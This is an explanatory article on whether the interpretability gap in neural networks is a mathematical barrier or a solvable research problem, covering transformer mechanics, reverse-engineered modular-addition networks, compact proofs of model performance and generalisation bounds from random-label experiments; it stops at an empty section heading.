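# Is the interpretability gap in neural networks a mathematical barrier or a problem that research is closing?

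## What can be seen in a trained network and what is not understood

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Networks recognise faces in photographs, translate text and play Go, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks too. Anyone with a trained network's file can read every one of its adjustable numbers, but nobody can yet fully explain what they mean or why the network does well on data it was never trained on, or fully predict what it will do next. Researchers use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between having all the numbers and being able to explain and predict the network's behaviour. They disagree about whether the gap is a mathematical barrier or a problem that ordinary research will solve.

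### How a network computes

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of numbers W, adds another list b, and passes the result through a simple function f:

a = f(Wx + b)

The entries of W and b are the parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers in a are the activations, which differ from input to input. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, with one activation per input position. For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and b = 0 turns the inputs 3 and 4 into the sum 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A common choice of f keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 2. For the inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. A large network performs billions of steps, none of them much harder than this calculation.

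Nobody picks the weights by hand. Programmers start with random ones, run the network on examples and measure how wrong its outputs are with a single number, the loss L. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope at which the loss changes when that weight changes, and the training program moves each weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it many times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

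People specify the training procedure and the measure of success, called the loss, and training produces whatever mechanism lowers it. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares this to gardening. A gardener can grow a tomato plant from seed by watering and weeding, without knowing how the plant works.

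Nearly all large language models share one design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, a typical block of the stack does two things:

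x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

The attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weightings over that position and the earlier ones, which sum to one, and adds in a mixture of what those positions hold, weighted accordingly. These weightings are activations, computed afresh for every text, while the parameters that produce them stay fixed. In "the keys to the cabinet are", attention can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts "is" or "are".

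The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get a longer list of neurons, applies f, and multiplies the result by a second table to return it to its original length. If the residual stream is 1,000 numbers wide and the MLP has 4,000 neurons, the layer holds about 8 million weights. After the last layer, a final table of weights turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

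The residual stream matters for interpreting a network because every layer adds to the same sum. A layer near the end can use what a layer near the beginning added, but nothing in the architecture labels which layer the information came from.

### Full access and four open questions

A researcher who has a network's weights can observe it more completely than a neuroscientist can observe a brain. Mark Crovella of Boston University told ABS-CBN's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* that it is as if every neuron had an instrument attached. He said that "everything that happens inside the model is fully known to us", but that researchers still have to find the right way to probe it. A researcher with the weights can also repeatedly change one activation, run the network again and compare the outputs. The developer has this access, and so does anyone else if the weights are published, but a customer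 who types questions into a commercial chatbot does not.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video-game character speaks a line because a person programmed it to, but no one can say in that much detail why a language model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. There is a complete record of the model's arithmetic, and in a strict sense it is an explanation, since each step follows from the one before. But Edward Lee observes in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?* that no person would accept billions or trillions of arithmetic operations as an explanation.

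"Understanding" a network can mean answering any of four questions, and progress on one need not bring progress on the others.

*What does a part represent?* Early work on vision networks found neurons that respond to wheels and others that respond to cars. In language models, most single neurons respond to many unrelated things. The leading hypothesis, superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers often train a small extra model, called a probe, to read a property from a layer's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still have to be careful about what they conclude from presence alone.

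A list of labelled parts does not yet explain what algorithm produces a network's output, because it does not show how the parts work together. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) object that much of the earlier work divides the system up and explains the pieces but does not explain how the whole works.

Guessing the algorithm from behaviour is risky too. In a conversation published as *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled a friend's test of an early ChatGPT. It correctly answered that an elephant is bigger than a cat, but when asked which of the two is *not* bigger, it said that neither was bigger than the other. Russell concluded that the model had no internal representation of large elephants and small cats to draw on, even for the answer it got right. But a network that represents the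 sizes correctly and mishandles the word "not" could also give these two answers. Telling which explanation is right requires examining the network's internals.

*Why does the network generalise?* A network generalises when it performs well on data that were not used in training. A network that has memorised its training examples can have the same loss on them as one that has found the rule behind them, so the training loss alone does not show which of the two a network has done. Even a full description of the finished algorithm would not explain why gradient descent arrived at a rule when memorising would have given the same loss.

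*What will it do on a new input?* For a single input, running the network answers this. It is hard to answer in advance for a whole class of inputs, such as every message a hostile user might send. Russell gives the example of Go programs that are rated around 5200, against about 3800 for the best humans, but fail to recognise certain groups of stones. Ordinary amateurs who know this can beat them regularly. The programs' long record of wins had not revealed this weakness.

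*State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (Geiger, 2024) lists control as an aim of interpretability alongside prediction and understanding. An engineer can sometimes steer a model's behaviour with only a rough idea of the mechanism, so successful steering is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

### What "fundamental barrier" can mean

People who call the gap fundamental may mean different things, and each claim would need a different kind of proof.

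The strongest claim for a mathematical barrier is that no algorithm can answer certain questions about a network. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Results of this kind do not apply to a network of fixed size that stores its numbers to limited precision and accepts inputs of limited length, because one could in principle try every input. Questions about a network can be undecidable only when something has no upper limit, such as the length of the text that a model may write and read back.

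Trying every input is infeasible in practice, because with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. This leads to a weaker claim, that an algorithm exists but every algorithm is too slow. Computer scientists usually prove such claims for the worst case, so typical cases may still be easy. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) applied this kind of argument to neural networks in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*.

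Another possible barrier is that no short explanation exists. A telephone directory is easy to read, but nothing much shorter can give everybody's number. If a network's behaviour is partly like that, a faithful account of it will be too long for anyone to hold in mind, no matter how quickly computers can produce it. Whether a short explanation exists is a separate question from how quickly one can be found. The product of two large primes, for example, can be explained by giving the two primes, and anyone can check them by multiplying, but no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them.

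Finally, there may be no single right explanation. Two descriptions of a network can divide it into different parts and steps and still fit all the evidence equally well, including evidence from inside the network. More data would then not help to choose between them. This would be a much bigger problem for the questions about representation and algorithm than for the question about prediction, because two descriptions that agree on every input predict the same behaviour.

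The practical obstacles are the size of the networks, the labour involved and poor tools, and they can be mistaken for mathematical barriers. Much of the early work consisted of researchers inspecting neurons one at a time. Amodei wrote that his company, Anthropic, had found only a small number of circuits (subsets of a network's parts that carry out one identifiable computation) through a manual process, and that he expected a model to contain millions. Attention weightings are easy to plot, and for a while many people read them as explanations of what a model was doing, until a dispute began in 2019 over whether they explain much. Money, automation and better methods can reduce all of these obstacles. They would not overturn a theorem, though they might make it irrelevant if the networks that people actually train turn out to be easy cases.

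### What researchers have said

People have overstated progress in interpretability before. In a 2023 briefing to the US President, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign against building superhuman AI, reports that researchers at the leading laboratories flatly denied this.

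The best-known pessimist is Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning. At a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2024, he said he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they might pick up interesting clues. Xataka, a Spanish technology site that reported the remark, does not quote him saying which reasons he meant, so any of the four senses could apply. He hoped instead that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be made to break down into interpretable parts.

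He later told the World Economic Forum (2026) that there are theoretical reasons to be almost sure that neural networks will not behave well. This is a separate claim about how networks behave, and a network could behave badly and still be interpretable.

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, took the other side in his essay of April 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years there would be a true "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Anh Nguyen of Auburn University told ABS-CBN that he agreed 2027 was possible for detecting biases and harmful intentions. Neither the goal nor the bet would require a full account of the algorithm, so Amodei and Bengio could both turn out to be right. A hospital scan can find a tumour even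 though nobody could describe the patient's cells one by one, and Amodei himself notes that people understand economies and snowflakes in principle without understanding them in detail.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds more directly to pessimists, whom it describes as believing that faithful explanations grow with the complexity of the system until they are useless. Potts replies that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a fair reply to the claim that the inside of a network is inaccessible. It is a weaker reply to the worry that explanations will be too long, because a closed, deterministic system can still have no short description. Potts also writes that the gains in safety so far have come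 mostly from behavioural testing, changes to training and sound software design, and that he still has no success story for interpretability to point to.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argues that networks are already far more readable than his colleagues believe. Xataka describes this as an ambitious hypothesis that is supported by experiments but not proven.

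The survey by Barez and colleagues, from November 2026, falls between these camps. Bengio is one of its senior advisers. They write that capabilities improved exponentially while methods for explaining the internals lagged behind, and they warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Their list of open problems includes incompleteness and scale, and one would expect such a list to contain obstacles that research can gradually overcome. But it also includes the relation between an interpretation and the truth, which is close to the question of whether a single right explanation exists. They write that it is not clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the safety failures that matter most.

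Six attempts to understand neural networks come first, ranging from work on a small network that does modular addition to an AI system that reads another model's weights. Each can show what people have managed to explain in a particular network, but not whether the same approach will work on every larger one. Four groups of proofs follow, on finding circuits, rival explanations, short explanations and what transformers can compute. These can prove that some things are impossible for any method under stated assumptions. They can't establish that the networks people train and use meet those assumptions.

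## Modular addition: a small network whose algorithm was recovered

Researchers have explained very few trained networks all the way from input to output. One is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Clocks work modulo 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. The task is a good test for interpretability because mathematicians understand it completely and a computer can try every possible input.

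### A network that generalises late

Interest in such tasks grew out of a puzzle about training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show that 5 comes after 4.

In their most dramatic example, a network learned division from half of the table. It got almost every training example right in under 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising before 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to do equally well on the other half. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised their examples in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

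### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what such a network had learned. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel), 512 MLP neurons and roughly 230,000 weights in total. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%.

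They found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Imagine the numbers spaced evenly around a circle, with the number n at the angle wn, where

w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round once in order, and with k = 2 they go round twice. The embedding, which is the table of weights that gives each token its first vector, stores the position of a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two positions in the way that school trigonometry prescribes:

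cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The final weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 sits at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle. The scores are:

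| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(9−c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The answer is 2, with 1 and 3 as runners-up. With 113 numbers on the circle, the runners-up would score 0.998, and a very small error could change the answer. The network avoids this by adding the scores from several circles with different frequencies. The waves all peak at the right answer but differ at the wrong ones. In the example, adding a second circle with k = 2 raises the score of the right answer to 2.00 and lowers the runners-up to 0.40. The trained network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

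### Evidence from inside the network

The network's answers could not show that it used this method, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the circles in its weights. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The embedding could have contained waves at all 56 distinct frequencies, but all but six were negligible, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Waves at those five frequencies also reproduced the table of weights between the neurons and the scores, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the table's size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

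The regular patterns in the weights could be a by-product of something else, so the team also did ablations, deleting or replacing part of a computation and measuring the effect on the loss. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except those five improved it by 70%, so the part of the output that the explanation leaves out was slightly harmful noise. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sum to the final weights raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

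This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives. But the team acknowledged that getting it took a lot of manual work, and they already knew the mathematics of the task.

### What changes before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. Their *restricted loss*, computed with only the five key frequencies in the scores, measures how well the rotation method would do by itself. Their *excluded loss*, computed on the training examples with those frequencies removed, measures how well the network could do by memorization.

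The excluded and restricted losses both changed well before the test accuracy did. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the rotation method. Test accuracy jumped only after that, when the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and stopped interfering. The team attributed this to weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

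The jump was therefore sudden only in the test results. But both measures depend on the key frequencies, which the team took from the fully trained network. The team also wrote that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

Weight decay may not be essential either. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without it or some other regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions), but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. The noise from that run's small random batches may have had a similar effect. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks, so the delay isn't limited to arithmetic and can be avoided there.

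*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already in the network. It examined networks that had seen so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%. The researchers read off the phases (starting angles) of the waves in the weights and used them to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8%. Some of that accuracy comes from the researchers' knowledge of the solution, because the idealisation supplies the clean shape of the waves.

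*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes where the frequencies come from in two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. Their initial strengths and phases determine which frequency dominates, and weight decay then prunes the others.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) objects that researchers have still not fully explained why gradient descent arrives at waves. The fact that waves can do modular addition does not mean that training has to find them. Even for this network, researchers are more certain of what the algorithm is than of why training produced it.

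### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues found. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock. It requires the network to multiply a number derived from a by one derived from b, which attention can do because it multiplies weightings by the contents of positions. Zhong and colleagues fixed the weightings at a constant value, so attention could only average the two inputs. These networks still learned to add perfectly.

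They did it with what the team called the pizza algorithm, which works inside the circle instead of around its edge. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, it takes the midpoint between the positions of 5 and 4. This lies in the direction 231.4°, at a distance of 0.90 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 462.9°, which is the same as 102.9°, the position of 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. Neurons can double an angle t without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for c becomes

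|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the method is unreliable when that distance is small. The numbers 5 and 1 are almost opposite on the seven-point circle, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre and a small error can change its direction. A pizza network cut down to one circle got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

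Clock and pizza networks both get every answer right, but they can be distinguished by the size of their scores. In the pizza network, the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between a and b, as the extra factor in the pizza formula predicts. When the team isolated each of the network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

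"The Clock and the Pizza" reports experiments that blended normal attention with constant attention in different proportions. Networks with more normal attention learned the clock algorithm and the others learned the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two groups. Wider networks needed more normal attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

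Most networks were not cleanly clocks or pizzas. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy arranged their numbers in circles by the team's strict standard. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues mostly left for later work to explain. Finding the algorithm in one network is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm in another, even when both have learned the same table. How different the algorithms are depends on how abstractly one describes them, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Clocks and pizzas are also different networks, and researchers can tell them apart by looking inside, so their variety is a milder problem than having two explanations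 that fit the same network equally well.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Knowing that a formula accounts for 95% of the variation doesn't tell us how much the other 5% matters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is right on at least, say, 95% of inputs without running it on all of them.

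Such a proof can be judged by its length, which is roughly the amount of calculation needed to check it, and by the tightness of its bound, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound but a very long proof, and requires no understanding of the network. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes no work but is useless. A good explanation makes the proof short while keeping the bound tight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade an explanation from any source. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof has to cover every way in which the network departs from the explanation.

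Gross and colleagues tried this on a task called max-of-k, in which a network reads k numbers and outputs the largest. They mostly used four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points. Each had one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

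The mechanism was simple. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, so the largest usually dominates, and the head copies whatever it attends to. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
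|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention and direct-path weights more cheaply | 2 million | 28.3% |

The 95.31% proof relies on a property of attention. If the network is right on simplified inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must be right on the full input that mixes them. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and guaranteed much lower accuracy.

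Small errors caused the most trouble when they accumulated. The amount of attention from one number to another depends on a table of weights that is the product of four smaller tables. One simple pattern in the product, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so dropping the rest does little harm. A shorter proof would simplify each of the four tables before multiplying them. Each simplification leaves a small remainder with no pattern anyone can describe, and a proof has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. For instance, if four factors are each 10% too large, their product is 46% too large, although random errors would mostly cancel. For the real tables, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

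Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation that a person could understand of why such errors do not build up in practice. If they are right, a network can be reliable for reasons that no short proof can capture, which would be a barrier of the "no short explanation" kind. But this conjecture is based on very small networks, and they suggest getting around the problem by replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates.

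### How far full explanations reach

Later work has filled gaps in the explanations of small networks. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered their network, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the MLP layer was still a black box. Earlier researchers had described the waves that go into the layer and the waves that come out, but not how neurons that only replace negative numbers with zero (a function called ReLU) turn one into the other.

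Yip and colleagues found that in pizza networks the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, as students do with thin rectangles in a first calculus course. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, at its own phase φ, and the exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. From this they derived a meaningful limit on the layer's error without running it on every input, and they confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

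Compact proofs have also helped with a disagreement over how networks perform other operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation idea to these networks, and a later team proposed a different algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof. For rearrangements of five objects, the proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. A lower guarantee for the other 55% could mean either that the explanation fits those networks less well or that the proof is too crude.

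Researchers now also use these small networks to check new interpretability methods. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) tested a new feature-finding method on a modular addition network because the exact solution was already known.

Larger models are much harder, partly because someone has to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove that step with a general method for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of many layers as sums of features from one shared dictionary. The researchers tested the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. That model is about 145 times the size of the network that Nanda and colleagues explained, but far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. They obtained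 a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer and none for the whole model.

Part of the problem is that the recipe treats each neuron as if a single feature drove it. On average the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total, although retraining the crosscoder raised this to 80% and made its reconstructions only about 20% worse. The errors also accumulate with depth. If ε is the possible error after one layer, the possible error after the next is

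K · ε + (the new error made in that layer)

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. With K = 2, an error could grow about a thousandfold in ten layers, even if the real network never stretches it that much. The researchers say that the recipe is not yet practical for large models, and they expect that other ways of splitting up the computation will reduce the error.

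## Random labels: why networks generalise to data they have not seen

For modular addition, researchers could name the rule a network had learned and check it on every possible sum. Nobody has a comparable rule for recognising a dog in a photograph or can test every photograph. For such tasks, researchers have mostly studied generalisation without knowing the rule the network learned. They ask whether success on the training examples guarantees success on new ones, and what property of the network or its training would explain that.

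### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Much of this work responds to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained standard image networks on it. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a ship might count as a frog, and trained the same networks again. These are the results without any regularisation:

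| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels contain nothing to learn, so the networks' test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Surprisingly, they still memorised 50,000 random training labels, and this took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. They could also memorise the labels when random noise replaced the pictures. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even though the team had not adjusted any training settings for random labels.

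Regularisation did not explain the difference between the two cases. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered Inception's test accuracy on the true CIFAR-10 labels from 89.05% to 85.75%. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but random guessing would score 0.1%.

Networks that memorise random labels may still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels? (2020)* reports that training a network on random labels can help it learn from new images later, but can also hurt because the later layers become too specialised.

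### Why the classical account failed

Suppose someone predicts ten coin tosses correctly. This is impressive if only one person tried, but if 1,024 people tried, we would expect one to succeed by luck. The classical theory of generalisation applies the same reasoning to a network's model class, which is the set of all functions the network could compute with some setting of its weights. If the class is limited, a good training score is unlikely to be luck, but if it contains a function for every possible labelling of the training examples, even a perfect score is no evidence that the network will do well on new data.

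Large networks are in the second situation. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the experiment rules out defending the classical theory on the grounds that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the class. If the reachable part were small enough for the theory to apply, training error and test error would be close together for random labels too. The test error on random labels has to be about 90%, so the training error would also have to be near 90%, but it was zero.

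### A guarantee from the size of a file

The classical count treats every function in the class alike. Another kind of guarantee depends on the length of the trained network's description. It assumes that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source.

Take a single network that somebody chose before looking at the data. Its training error is the share of the n training examples that it gets wrong, and its test error is the probability that it gets a new one wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the training error is too optimistic by t or more:

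P(test error ≥ training error + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

This does not yet cover a trained network, because training selected it for doing well on these very examples. The argument has to cover every network that training might have produced. If C bits are enough to describe any of them, there are at most 2^C. The chance that at least one of them looks too good by t is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

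2^C · e^(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The code for describing networks has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise one could invent a code that describes the trained network in a single bit. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a more general proof that divides δ unequally among the networks, with larger shares for those considered more likely beforehand. This allows descriptions of different lengths, so C can be the length of the description of the network that training found. The formula then holds unchanged if no description is the beginning of another.

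With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network that takes 10,000 bits to describe gets

√((6,931 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 0.26

If a network can be described in about 10,000 bits and makes no errors on 50,000 training images, it will be wrong on at most about 26% of new images, with 95% confidence. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to describe, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1,490%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. With 50,000 examples, the bound reaches 100% at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

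Memorised random labels cannot fit under that limit. Each label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them need about 166,000 bits, because random labels almost never have a pattern that would shorten the list. The classical count gave the same result for the network that generalised and the one that memorised. A bound based on description length can distinguish them if someone can compress the network that generalised.

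### Getting the bound below 100%

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, saved bits by giving up precision. If a network works equally well with a weight anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3, there is no need to record that training left it at 0.2538. They replaced the trained network with a cloud of networks around it and used gradient descent to adjust the cloud, balancing its training error against the size of the bound. The bound on the cloud's average error has almost the same form as before:

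average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1))

Here P is a cloud fixed before training, Q is the adjusted cloud, and KL(Q‖P), which replaces C ln 2, measures how far Q has moved from P. Bounds of this type are called PAC-Bayes bounds.

On a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy obtained guarantees of at most 16–22% error for networks with many more weights than training examples, while the measured error on held-out images was about 3%. They wrote that they could demonstrate real generalisation but could not fully explain how good it was. Their guarantee also applies to a network that draws new weights from the cloud each time it runs, which is not how people use networks. Later work did better on harder images. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

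Other researchers kept the original network and measured its complexity by the size of its weights, or by how far training had moved them. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that generalisation bounds based on these measures could get worse with more data. The trends in their MNIST experiments imply that ten times as many examples cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but made the bounds almost five times larger. They had updated the weights after every example, and the problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch.

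Nagarajan and Kolter then proved a limit on the method behind these bounds, uniform convergence, which requires a guarantee to hold for every network in some set at once. They made the set as small as they could, including only networks that gradient descent would actually produce for the task, all with a test error of at most ε. Even so, the method could guarantee only that the error was no more than roughly 1 − ε. For networks that are right 99% of the time, it could guarantee only that they are wrong no more than about 99% of the time. This happens because, for almost any training set, the set of networks includes one that gradient descent would have produced from other data and that gets nearly all of the training examples wrong. Their intuition is that the learned boundary between two classes is simple on the whole but has microscopic irregularities.

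The theorem covers only three constructed cases: a linear classifier, a wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with frozen hidden weights. It also shows that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in those cases. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning (2022)* adds that the failure is specific to a particular algorithm and source of data, so it does not contradict the classical theorems about learning in general. The result is a barrier to one proof technique, but the networks in the examples do generalise, and another technique might explain why.

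### More weights and fewer errors

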